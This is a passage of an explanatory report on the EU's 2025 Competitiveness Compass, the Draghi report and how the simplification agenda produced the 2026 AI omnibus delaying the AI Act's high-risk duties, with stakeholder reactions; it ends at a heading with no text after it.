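# The EU Competitiveness Compass of 2025 and the simplification of AI rules

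## What the Compass says about AI and about cutting regulation

*A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) is an economic plan that the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, published on 29 January 2025 to guide its work for five years. It deals with energy, trade, skills and finance as much as with artificial intelligence. For AI, the Commission promises public support for the companies that build and use it in Europe, and a large cut in what firms spend on complying with EU rules. The second promise led to a regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed the heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act.

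The Compass is a communication, a document in which the Commission tells the other EU institutions what it intends to do. European Movement Ireland, an organisation that explains EU affairs to the Irish public, describes a communication as a planning instrument that is usually not legislation and is not legally binding. The EU treaties make regulations, directives and decisions binding, but not communications. The Compass therefore did not change any company's legal rights or duties. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, pass EU laws, and they could reject anything in the plan. The Compass still mattered because in most fields only the Commission can propose an EU law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the Compass the "North Star" of the Commission's work.

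### The AI Act as it stood in January 2025

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, half a year before the Compass, and imposes stricter duties on uses that could do more harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The original Act contained eight bans, which took effect in February 2025. The amending law of 2026, known as the AI omnibus, added a ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

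High-risk systems come next, and nearly all of the later dispute concerns them. Some are stand-alone systems whose uses the Act lists in Annex III, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Others are parts of products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the AI in a surgical robot. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. Below this level, the Act mostly requires openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. It places no new duties on the great majority of systems, such as spam filters.

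The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products like chatbots. Every provider of such a model has some documentation duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The legislators set different start dates for different parts of the AI Act. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. When the Commission published the Compass, none of the Act's duties yet applied, though the bans were to take effect four days later.

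Those dates depended on harmonised standards, which turn the Act's broad duties for high-risk AI into technical steps and tests. One such duty is that training data must be "sufficiently representative". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. A provider can comply without a standard, but has to work out alone what the Act requires and defend that reading before the authorities. The standards for high-risk AI were not ready in January 2025.

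An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several laws at once, in this case to simplify them. Its advantage is speed, since one negotiation can change many laws. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* describes the Commission's omnibus agenda as a set of thematic packages, in fields from sustainability to agriculture and security, meant to reduce bureaucracy and remove contradictions between EU laws by 2030.

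### What Draghi had recommended

The Commission based the Compass on a report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. Von der Leyen had asked for the report, and Draghi delivered it in September 2024 in two parts, a strategy and a much longer volume of analysis by sector, both titled *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). Politicians have since cited the Draghi report in support of many positions on AI regulation.

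The second part of *The future of European competitiveness* deals mostly with capital, computing power and market size when it discusses AI. It reports that American organisations developed 73% of the foundation models released since 2017, and Chinese ones 15%. Venture capitalists invested about 8 billion dollars in AI in the EU in 2023, against 68 billion in the United States. Only 11% of EU companies used AI, while the EU's target for 2030 was 75%. Draghi attributed the EU's weakness in AI, cloud and quantum computing to too little risk capital, too few specialists, and a single market still divided by national rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service's (2025) summary of the report has the same emphasis, putting connectivity, computing infrastructure and electronics first and simpler rules after them.

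At the end of his diagnosis, Draghi turned to the AI Act. He called the ambitions of the Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, "commendable", but argued that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European developers. A firm that cannot tell which rules apply to it, or that faces different readings of the GDPR in different member states, may not pursue a new AI product. The cost of finding out falls hardest on young firms without legal departments. Draghi therefore saw an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. He proposed fairly mild changes, "without lowering consumer standards": simpler GDPR rules and uniform enforcement, the removal of overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, and wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's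 supervision.

The figures behind this argument are about the GDPR. Draghi cited compliance costs of up to €500,000 for smaller firms and up to €10 million for large ones. He also cited a study which found that, after the GDPR, EU companies stored 26% less data than comparable American companies and processed 15% less. He had no such figures for the AI Act and could not have had any, because the Act had been in force for less than six weeks. The assumption that its costs would resemble the GDPR's was a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one.

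The first part of the Draghi report is sharper in tone. It counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It uses the AI Act as its example of a precautionary law because some state-of-the-art models already exceed the computing threshold for general-purpose models. This criticism is weak, since legislators set the threshold to catch the most capable models and it is unsurprising that some exceed it.

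Draghi's proposals for AI were mostly programmes of public support. He recommended:

- more capacity for AI training in the EU's public supercomputers, which the joint body EuroHPC runs, with free computing time for small firms in exchange for shares or royalties;
- a plan to develop AI models for ten industries, from cars to healthcare, using data that companies would pool under protection from antitrust enforcement;
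- a "CERN-like AI incubator", after the European particle physics laboratory, to coordinate this work;
- a new law, the EU Cloud and AI Development Act, to hold the measures together;
- a fast review of the main AI regulations at regular intervals, for example every three years.

The last item is the closest that the chapter on AI comes to reopening the AI Act, and it describes routine maintenance.

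A separate chapter on governance dealt with simplification across all EU law. In it, Draghi asked the Commission to carry out the 25% cut in reporting obligations it had already announced, and to go as far as 50% for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. He also wanted each new Commission to spend at least six months testing existing law before proposing more. He wrote that the Commission should "postpone initiatives" that are particularly problematic for innovation or that weigh too heavily on SMEs. That sentence is weak support for delaying the AI Act, because it follows a passage about a competitiveness test for new proposals and draft acts, and the AI Act was already law. Draghi did not call for suspending or delaying the Act in either this chapter or the one on AI.

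### The AI programmes in the Compass

The Commission adopted almost all of Draghi's framework. The Compass has three "transformational imperatives": closing the innovation gap with the United States and China, combining decarbonisation with competitiveness, and reducing dependencies while increasing security. Five "horizontal enablers" apply across all three: simplification, the single market, financing, skills and jobs, and the coordination of national with EU policy. AI falls under the first imperative and simplification under the enablers, in a separate chapter, and the two chapters hardly refer to each other.

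The Compass first addresses AI developers' need for computing power and data. Training a large model takes more computing power than most European start-ups can buy, so the European Commission proposed "AI factories", centres built on the EuroHPC supercomputers where start-ups, researchers and industry can train and improve models. "AI gigafactories" would do the same for very large models, with both public and private investment. The Cloud and AI Development Act was to mobilise that investment and set minimum criteria for cloud services offered in Europe. The Commission also announced a Data Union Strategy, which would make it easier to share public and private data and simplify the rules on data.

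The Commission also wanted to increase demand for AI. According to the Compass, only 13% of EU businesses used AI. An Apply AI Strategy was to raise that share in manufacturing, energy, pharmaceuticals, finance and other sectors, and to bring AI into public services. The Commission was more cautious about the "CERN for AI". It wrote that such a body "could" coordinate industrial uses of AI and AI for science, but gave no date, budget or location for it.

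| Measure | Date planned in the Compass | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | First quarter of 2025 | EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites, the last six in October 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | No separate date; through the Cloud and AI Development Act | 76 expressions of interest; no site chosen |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 | No proposal yet |
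| Apply AI Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Published in October 2025 |
| AI in Science Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Published in October 2025 |
| Data Union Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Published in November 2025 |
| "CERN for AI" | None | Pilot for AI in science, named RAISE, launched in November 2025 |

The strategies, which the Commission can adopt alone, came out within two months of their planned dates. Measures that needed legislation or billions of euros moved more slowly. The Compass's paragraphs on AI give no funding figure for any of these programmes, but two weeks later von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to support the gigafactories by amending the EuroHPC regulation instead of waiting for the Cloud and AI Development Act. The AI factories have become a settled part of EU policy, and the Commission presents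 them on its 2026 page about the AI Act as one of the measures that accompany the law.

The AI paragraphs of the Compass omit some of Draghi's more unusual ideas, including the exchange of computing time for shares, antitrust protection for companies that pool data, and a review of AI regulation every three years. Sandboxes remain, as part of a planned European Innovation Act for innovative companies in general.

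### The simplification chapter

Section 2.1 of the Compass sets the targets that later mattered for the AI Act. The Commission wants to cut administrative burden by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for SMEs by the end of its term in 2029.

The Commission had already announced the 25% target in 2023, but only for reporting requirements, which are duties to send information to authorities at intervals. The Compass applies it to all administrative burdens, including record-keeping, labelling, registration and permit applications. Its target for SMEs is lower than the one Draghi recommended (35% against "up to 50%") but applies to a larger total. Which of the two would save a small firm more depends on how much of its paperwork is reporting.

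Even the wider base leaves out much of the cost of regulation. The Draghi report, following the Commission's own guidelines, divides regulatory costs into administrative burden, charges such as fees and levies, and adjustment costs, meaning the staff, equipment and outside services that a firm needs to change what it does. Only the first of these counts towards the targets. The AI Act would impose both administrative and adjustment costs on the provider of a high-risk AI system. Writing the technical documentation is an administrative cost, while collecting better training data or redesigning the system so that a person can overrule it is an adjustment cost. The Commission could therefore pursue its 25% target by trimming the Act's forms and registrations without changing its substantive requirements. The European Commission's *Steering the EU towards greater sustainable competitiveness*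 (2025), a short summary issued on the same day, blurs this distinction by promising to reduce "the regulatory and administrative burden on firms", which is broader than what the targets cover.

The chapter also announces a new category of company, the small mid-cap, for firms that are too big to count as SMEs but not yet large. Many EU laws exempt SMEs or give them lighter duties, and a firm loses that relief all at once when it hires its 250th employee. Draghi had complained that the EU had no agreed definition of mid-sized firms and hardly any statistics on them, so lawmakers mostly overlooked them. The Commission responded by extending some of the relief to small mid-caps, and in May 2025 it set the category's upper limit at 750 employees.

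Finally, the Commission committed to reviewing existing EU law, with each commissioner responsible for their own field, and to presenting the results as a series of omnibus proposals. The plan left out Draghi's proposed six-month pause before any new legislation, so the review would run alongside new proposals. The commitment covered every field of law, including digital rules, and so exposed the AI Act to amendment more than anything in the paragraphs on AI did.

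### Where the AI Act appears

The Compass mentions the AI Act once, approvingly, in its chapter on innovation. The European Commission wrote that Europe had led the way in giving digital companies a "stable and secure framework", and listed the Act as an example alongside laws on data sharing and the cybersecurity of products. It then wrote that the focus "must now be" on talent and industrial development. The word "now" could suggest that the Commission had finished making rules and wanted to turn to industry. It is much harder to read it as a sign that the Commission was about to reopen a law it had just praised for its stability, and the Compass does not propose delaying or amending the Act. The European Commission's *Digital initiatives under the Competitiveness Compass* (2025), a notice for readers interested in digital policy, highlights the gigafactories and Apply AI but does not mention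 the AI Act.

Two passages elsewhere come somewhat closer. One concerns record-keeping under the GDPR, which already exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a register of how they process personal data, unless they process such data regularly, as most companies do. The passage shows that the Commission was willing to change a major digital law, if only its paperwork requirements.

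The other is a sentence in section 2.2, on the single market, about giving companies legal security where harmonised standards are missing. It refers to EU product law in general, but it closely fits the position of high-risk AI providers, who had a legal deadline and no standard to work from. The sentence leaves the remedy open, and postponement was only one option. Article 41 of the AI Act already allowed the Commission to write "common specifications", its own technical rules that give providers the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. On the wording of the Compass alone, common specifications would have been a more natural reading than postponement.

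Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR* that Draghi backed a pause of the AI Act's high-risk rules at a conference on 16 September 2025. This was a year after his report and nearly eight months after the Compass. By then the Commission was already preparing a digital package, and talks on postponing the Act were under way.

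## How the agenda reached the AI Act

On 11 February 2025, thirteen days after the Compass, the Commission adopted a second communication, *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025), on how it would simplify EU law. It repeats the Compass's targets for cutting administrative burden and states them in euros. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, estimated recurring administrative costs in the EU at €150 billion in 2022, so a 25% cut would be €37.5 billion.

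The Commission announced a "digital package" that dealt mainly with cybersecurity reporting and data rules. It also promised to assess, within the first year of its mandate, whether the EU's digital laws as a whole suited businesses such as SMEs and small mid-caps. An endnote lists the laws it had in mind, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The assessment was to go "beyond necessary guidance and standards", which left room for changing the laws themselves. Nothing in the Compass pointed as clearly to the possibility of amending the AI Act. The Commission took office on 1 December 2024 and proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, just before its first year ended.

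### From February to November 2025

Also on 11 February, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people who sue for compensation after an AI system harms them. A claimant usually has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when only the company knows how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume the causal link. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on the text, but in its communication of the same day it wrote that simplification is often a further reason for dropping a stalled proposal. The withdrawal did not change the AI Act. Claimants can still use national fault rules and the revised Product Liability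 Directive, which covers software and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026.

In the AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025, the Commission still offered companies help with the existing rules, including a service desk for questions about the AI Act. On the same day it opened a consultation on the Apply AI Strategy, with questions about difficulties in applying the law. This and two other digital consultations that spring drew a total of 718 responses, according to Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), the file in which Estonia's government office circulated the AI omnibus with the Commission's explanatory memorandum.

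CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of the end of April 2025 for delivering the AI Act's harmonised standards. In June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told national ministers that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk duties and the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no stop-the-clock, no grace period and no pause. The rules for general-purpose models took effect as planned on 2 August.

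The refusal on high-risk systems lasted four and a half months. On 16 September, the day Draghi publicly backed a pause, the Commission opened a call for evidence on the whole digital package. The call drew 513 responses, and a separate panel of small firms produced 106 more. On 19 November the Commission proposed the AI omnibus and the data omnibus together.

### A start date tied to standards

The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to its own formal decision that companies had enough support to comply. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no decision, they would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for products.

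If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the support was in place, a provider of stand-alone systems would have had to comply from 1 August 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have changed nothing for that provider, because the final date would have arrived first.

The mechanism addressed a real problem, since a company that must comply before the standards exist may build its system to the wrong specification and have to pay to rebuild it. But the proposal defined the trigger loosely. The necessary support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, so the Commission could have started the countdown once its own guidelines were ready or waited until every standard was finished. Companies might have had only six months' notice of the start date. The Commission would also have gained considerable control over when a law made by Parliament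 and the Council took effect.

The Commission published no impact assessment. In the memorandum, it called the amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that there were no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the start date, since fixed dates and common specifications were obvious alternatives.

### Why Parliament and the Council fixed the dates

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). By then Parliament and the Council largely agreed on the timetable, and the law firm A&O Shearman listed fixed dates among the points on which their positions were converging. Both wanted to prevent legal uncertainty, which was Parliament's reason for the delay according to Vaid Dhulia's *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (2026).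 In recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they add that they want to avoid further delays.

Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's two final dates, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, and deleted the mechanism that could have brought the duties forward. Companies now know when the duties start, but these are the latest dates the Commission had proposed, sixteen and twelve months after the original ones. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the new timetable as a way to have standards in place before the rules start. However, the duties no longer depend on the standards and will apply even if the standards are late again. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have the supporting material ready "in due time", with no consequence if it fails.

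The rules for AI in regulated products were harder to settle. The negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not agree on how the Act should apply to the products in Annex I. A new law had to be in force by 2 August 2026, or the original duties for stand-alone systems would have applied while the standards were still missing. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

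Parliament approved the text on 16 June. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, which means more than a quarter of those voting abstained. The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

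### The other changes

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | From 2 August 2028 |
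| AI literacy | Firms must ensure that staff have a sufficient level | No duty on firms; authorities encourage them | Firms must support staff in developing it; no guaranteed level |
| Registration of systems that the provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Duty to register | No duty | Duty to register, with less information |
| Sensitive personal data for finding bias | Providers of high-risk systems only | All providers and deployers, where necessary | All providers and deployers, where strictly necessary |
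| Small mid-caps | Same treatment as large firms | Much of the relief given to SMEs | Much of the relief given to SMEs, with less on fines |
| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | AI requirements move into machinery law |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |

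On several points, including registration, Parliament and the Council restored part of what the Commission had wanted to remove. A provider whose system falls within an Annex III field can decide that the system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to end registration for such systems and require only an internal record of the provider's reasoning, which authorities could request. The public would then have had no way of knowing which companies had exempted themselves. The final text keeps the entry in the public database but shortens it.

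The rule on bias concerns data such as ethnicity, health or religion, which the GDPR protects most strictly. A developer often cannot tell whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The regulation now lets providers and deployers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, must not share it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

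The Commission's AI Office gains the most power. It becomes the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, critical infrastructure and the courts. The Commission had wanted to define the Office's enforcement powers later, in a measure of its own, but the legislators wrote them into the law. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines.

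The original plan did not include the new bans. Agence Europe links them to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which was used to undress people in photographs. A company may not offer a system intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. It also may not offer a system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. In February 2025 the Commission had asked the legislators to pass its simplification proposals without reopening other parts of the laws. They reopened other parts anyway, in this case making the Act stricter.

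For products, they loosened the rules more than the Commission had proposed. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only improves convenience or performance does not make a product high-risk. They also removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can cease to apply.

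### An example: recruitment software

Software for ranking job applicants, sold by a company with 400 employees and an annual turnover of €80 million, would be high-risk under both versions of the Act. Annex III lists recruitment, and the company could not claim the exemption for narrow tasks because its software profiles individuals. The company could check its own conformity, but the omnibus would leave it with all the duties of a high-risk provider, including risk management, human oversight, registration and monitoring after sale.

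The omnibus moved the company's compliance deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Employers who use the software have their own duties, such as telling applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and these also start sixteen months later.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for the Act's grace period. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Because the duties now begin later, the company can launch a new version in October 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays essentially the same. Software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for a product that changes often, but a company with a stable product now has a reason to launch before December 2027.

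With 400 employees, the company is also a small mid-cap, so it may use a simplified form for its technical documentation. The Act caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large firms face the higher of the two limits, while SMEs, and now small mid-caps, face the lower. The company's maximum fine therefore drops from €15 million to €2.4 million. It can also use sensitive data now to test its software for ethnic bias, well before the law requires it to look for bias.

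### What caused the delay

The Compass's influence is clearest in the relief for small mid-caps. The Commission had announced this category in the Compass and added it to the AI Act through the omnibus. Late standards cannot explain that change, and the large companies behind the July letter had little to gain from it. The AI omnibus is also the seventh package in the series of omnibuses that the Compass promised.

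The shared targets are weaker evidence. In the memorandum, the Commission estimates that the AI omnibus could save between €297 million and €433 million. Even if all of that counted towards the €37.5 billion target, it would amount to about 1%, so the target alone would have given the Commission little reason to reopen the AI Act.

The official documents do not credit the Compass. The memorandum opens by citing *A simpler and faster Europe* and later cites the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, but not the Compass. The adopted regulation does not cite it either. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Council's press release of 29 June 2026, traces the simplification agenda to the Draghi report, Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the single market, and the Budapest declaration of November 2024, in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The European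 Commission's *Simplification, implementation and enforcement* starts with von der Leyen's political guidelines for 2024–2029 and moves straight to the February communication. In her foreword to a European Commission progress report (2025), von der Leyen wrote that simplification had gained momentum since the Draghi and Letta reports.

The Compass may still have had influence despite this silence, because the Commission prepared it alongside the February communication. A leaked draft of that communication has 29 January 2025 in its file name, the day the Compass came out. The final version cites the Compass in an endnote, on the separate question of when EU law should leave member states no room for their own rules. The two documents seem to come from the same programme, which EU leaders had already endorsed in 2024. Without the Compass, the Commission would probably still have had its targets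 and omnibuses.

Late standards best explain which duties the EU postponed. It delayed the high-risk duties, which depend on the missing standards. The companies had also asked for a delay to the rules on general-purpose models, which do not depend on them, but did not get one. Virkkunen had linked a possible delay to the standards a month before the companies wrote. The Commission could have responded to the lack of standards by writing common specifications. Instead it chose to amend the Act, at a time when it was amending many other laws in the same way. The simplification agenda, of which the Compass was one statement, made that choice much easier.

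Lobbying probably had some effect. The standards had been late throughout, but the Commission went from flatly refusing a delay in July to proposing one in November. The companies had asked for twenty-four months and got sixteen for stand-alone systems. The treatment of machinery is harder to attribute to late standards, because a delay alone would have solved that problem, and manufacturers got a lasting change.

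The case that American pressure brought simplification to the AI Act rests mostly on timing. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day of the simplification communication, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Yet the rules on general-purpose models, which burden American developers most, took effect on schedule. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to compromise, but it does not explain which part of the Act the Commission chose to delay.

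### The data omnibus and later plans

Parliament and the Council separated the AI omnibus from its companion, the data omnibus (COM(2025) 837), because only the AI omnibus faced the August deadline. They had not adopted the data omnibus when the Council approved the AI omnibus in June 2026.

The broader of the two proposals would, according to Riigikantselei, merge several data laws into the Data Act and create a single channel for companies to report cyber incidents. It would also change the GDPR's definition of personal data, reduce the number of cookie banners, and confirm that companies may use personal data to develop AI where they have a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. That last change could matter more to AI developers than most of the AI omnibus, because it affects the data they train their models on. Riigikantselei reports that the two proposals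 together are forecast to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, with less than a tenth of that coming from the AI omnibus.

The Commission is also carrying out a "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. Under the February 2025 plan, such reviews supply the simplification measures for each annual work programme, including the one for 2027. The AI Act is among the laws the Commission set out to review, so the new dates may not be the last change to it.

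## How business, civil society and scholars judged it

The argument about the Compass began before the Commission published it, and at first it hardly touched on AI.

### First reactions to the Compass

On 13 January 2025 almost 270 organisations publicly called on von der Leyen, in an open letter, to give up deregulation. The initiators, listed in CAN Europe's *EU Competitiveness Compass must safeguard social and environmental protections* (2025), included the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The signatories accepted that simpler procedures can be more efficient, but objected to calling laws that protect workers and the environment "red tape". According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Von der Leyen's Competitiveness Compass* (2025), von der Leyen had not replied six weeks after they first sent the letter.

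Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that reopening laws already agreed would give lobbyists new chances to weaken the parts they disliked. He was partly right about the AI Act. Machinery makers won a lasting change, but the reopening also let Parliament and the Council add a ban on sexual deepfakes.

Business welcomed the plan and wanted it carried out quickly. IEU Monitoring's *BusinessEurope welcomes Competitiveness Compass and urges its swift translation into concrete action* (2025) reproduces several statements made the day the plan was published. BusinessEurope, the confederation of national employers' federations, wanted the Commission to start by reducing regulatory burdens and red tape. The German industry federation BDI asked the Commission to restrain its zeal for digital regulation and invest in microelectronics and AI. EuroCommerce, which represents retailers,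 wanted more proportionate rules but complained that authorities did too little to enforce existing ones against online sellers.

The Commission invited employers and unions to endorse the Compass, but the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) declined the same day. Its general secretary, Esther Lynch, called quality jobs "an afterthought to deregulation". ETUC feared that a planned EU-wide company regime would let firms escape national labour law, and it objected to giving companies public money without social conditions.

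The European consumer organisation, BEUC, was milder. In *EU competitiveness* (2025), it agreed that Europe was losing ground and argued that people buy more readily when they feel protected. It wanted the EU to help companies comply with existing rules and then enforce them, a position fairly close to the Commission's at the time. None of these statements by BusinessEurope, ETUC and BEUC mentioned the AI Act.

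### The Commission's defence

When the Commission proposed the two digital omnibuses in November 2025, it was already answering the charge of deregulation. "Simplification is not deregulation," an official told reporters at a briefing, according to Cyprus Mail. A year later Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, set out the argument more fully at a privacy conference in Brussels. He said the aim was to remove duplication, make the law more coherent and certain, and lower the cost of compliance without weakening protection (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

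The argument is strongest where several laws require the same thing. Reporting one cyberattack to three authorities on three forms protects a company's customers no better than reporting it once. McGrath could also point to new laws that the Commission proposed in autumn 2026, which it would hardly have done if it simply wanted fewer rules. The Digital Fairness Act would address manipulative design and limit some interactions with AI chatbots, and the KIDS Act would restrict minors' access to social media.

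However, parts of the AI omnibus fit McGrath's description badly. The plan to end registration for systems that providers consider exempt would have removed a public record that duplicated nothing. Postponing a duty also doesn't make it simpler. The Commission had a separate and better argument for the delay, which was that the standards were missing.

### Business and Draghi: overlapping rules and slow reform

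Companies complain more about the combined effect of the digital laws than about any single law. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), a consultation response on behalf of AI start-ups and small firms, lists overlapping transparency duties, duplicate documentation and assessments, and enforcement that differs between member states.

If a bank wants to use AI to decide on loans, for example, the GDPR will usually require it to assess the risks to applicants' personal data, and the AI Act requires it to assess the effects on their fundamental rights. Much of the analysis is the same, so legislators in 2024 allowed the bank to build the second assessment on the first. But the bank still answers to a data-protection authority under the GDPR and normally to its financial supervisor under the AI Act, and the two may disagree.

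In a speech on 16 September 2025, Draghi made the best-known case for a pause (Draghi 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). Most of the speech was about energy, defence and investment. On digital rules, he was harsher about the GDPR than about the AI Act. He said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones, and asked for "radical simplification", including of the extra rules that member states had added. He was fairly relaxed about the parts of the AI Act already in force, saying that the bans had caused no major complications and that codes of practice and guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what.

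He was more worried about the high-risk rules because they would cover areas such as health and critical infrastructure. He wanted to pause them "until we better understand the drawbacks". But companies and regulators learn most about a rule's drawbacks by applying it, though they would still have learned something from sandboxes and work on the standards during a pause.

Draghi also proposed that authorities enforce the rules after the event, judging models by what they can do and by "demonstrated risks". This would have changed the Act far more than a pause would, since a provider must meet most of the high-risk duties before selling a system. Enforcement after the event works well for harms that people notice, but an applicant whom a bank's software wrongly rejects may never learn why, in which case no one complains. Parliament and the Council granted a delay but kept the advance checks.

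Draghi also complained that progress was too slow. He asked for results "within months, not years" and said that presenting inertia as respect for the rule of law was complacency. By July 2026, many of the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies that Politico interviewed found the simplification drive slow, costly and complicated, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026). Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope said the drive was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

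The complaint is unfair when applied to the AI omnibus, which became law just over eight months after the Commission proposed it, but it fits the data omnibus much better. The Council agreed its position on the data proposal only on 22 October 2026, and Parliament still had none in late November, so negotiations between them had not begun.

The large technology companies also considered the reforms too small. CCIA Europe is a trade association whose members include big American platforms. In October, before the proposals came out, CCIA Europe (2025) argued that simplification must "fundamentally restructure the EU rulebook" and not merely adjust procedures in a few laws. The following spring, CCIA Europe (2026) made 18 recommendations, on subjects from data and AI to content moderation, and cited the Draghi report and the Compass as the political mandate for them. The Compass is a weak mandate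 for recommendations this broad, since its targets cover only administrative burden.

In its response to the Commission's digital fitness check, Meta (2026) called regulation "a primary cause" of Europe's digital decline. It noted that Europe's share of the global market value of technology, media and telecoms companies had fallen from 30% in 2000 to 7%. These two figures, a quarter of a century apart, do not show how much of the fall came after the GDPR began to apply in 2018, and the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet begun to apply.

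Businesses were divided over the Commission's work programme for 2027. In *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området* (4 November 2026), the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, welcomed the plan to look for more digital rules to simplify. The same day, EUbusiness' *Commission Work Programme 2027* (2026) carried a protest from SMEunited, the association of small firms, under a title calling the programme an agenda "that does not deliver for SMEs". SMEunited was angry that the Commission was withdrawing a proposed law against late payment, an additional rule that small firms wanted. Its president, Davide Galli, argued that small suppliers need the law's help because they cannot bargain freely with large customers.

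### The charge of deregulation

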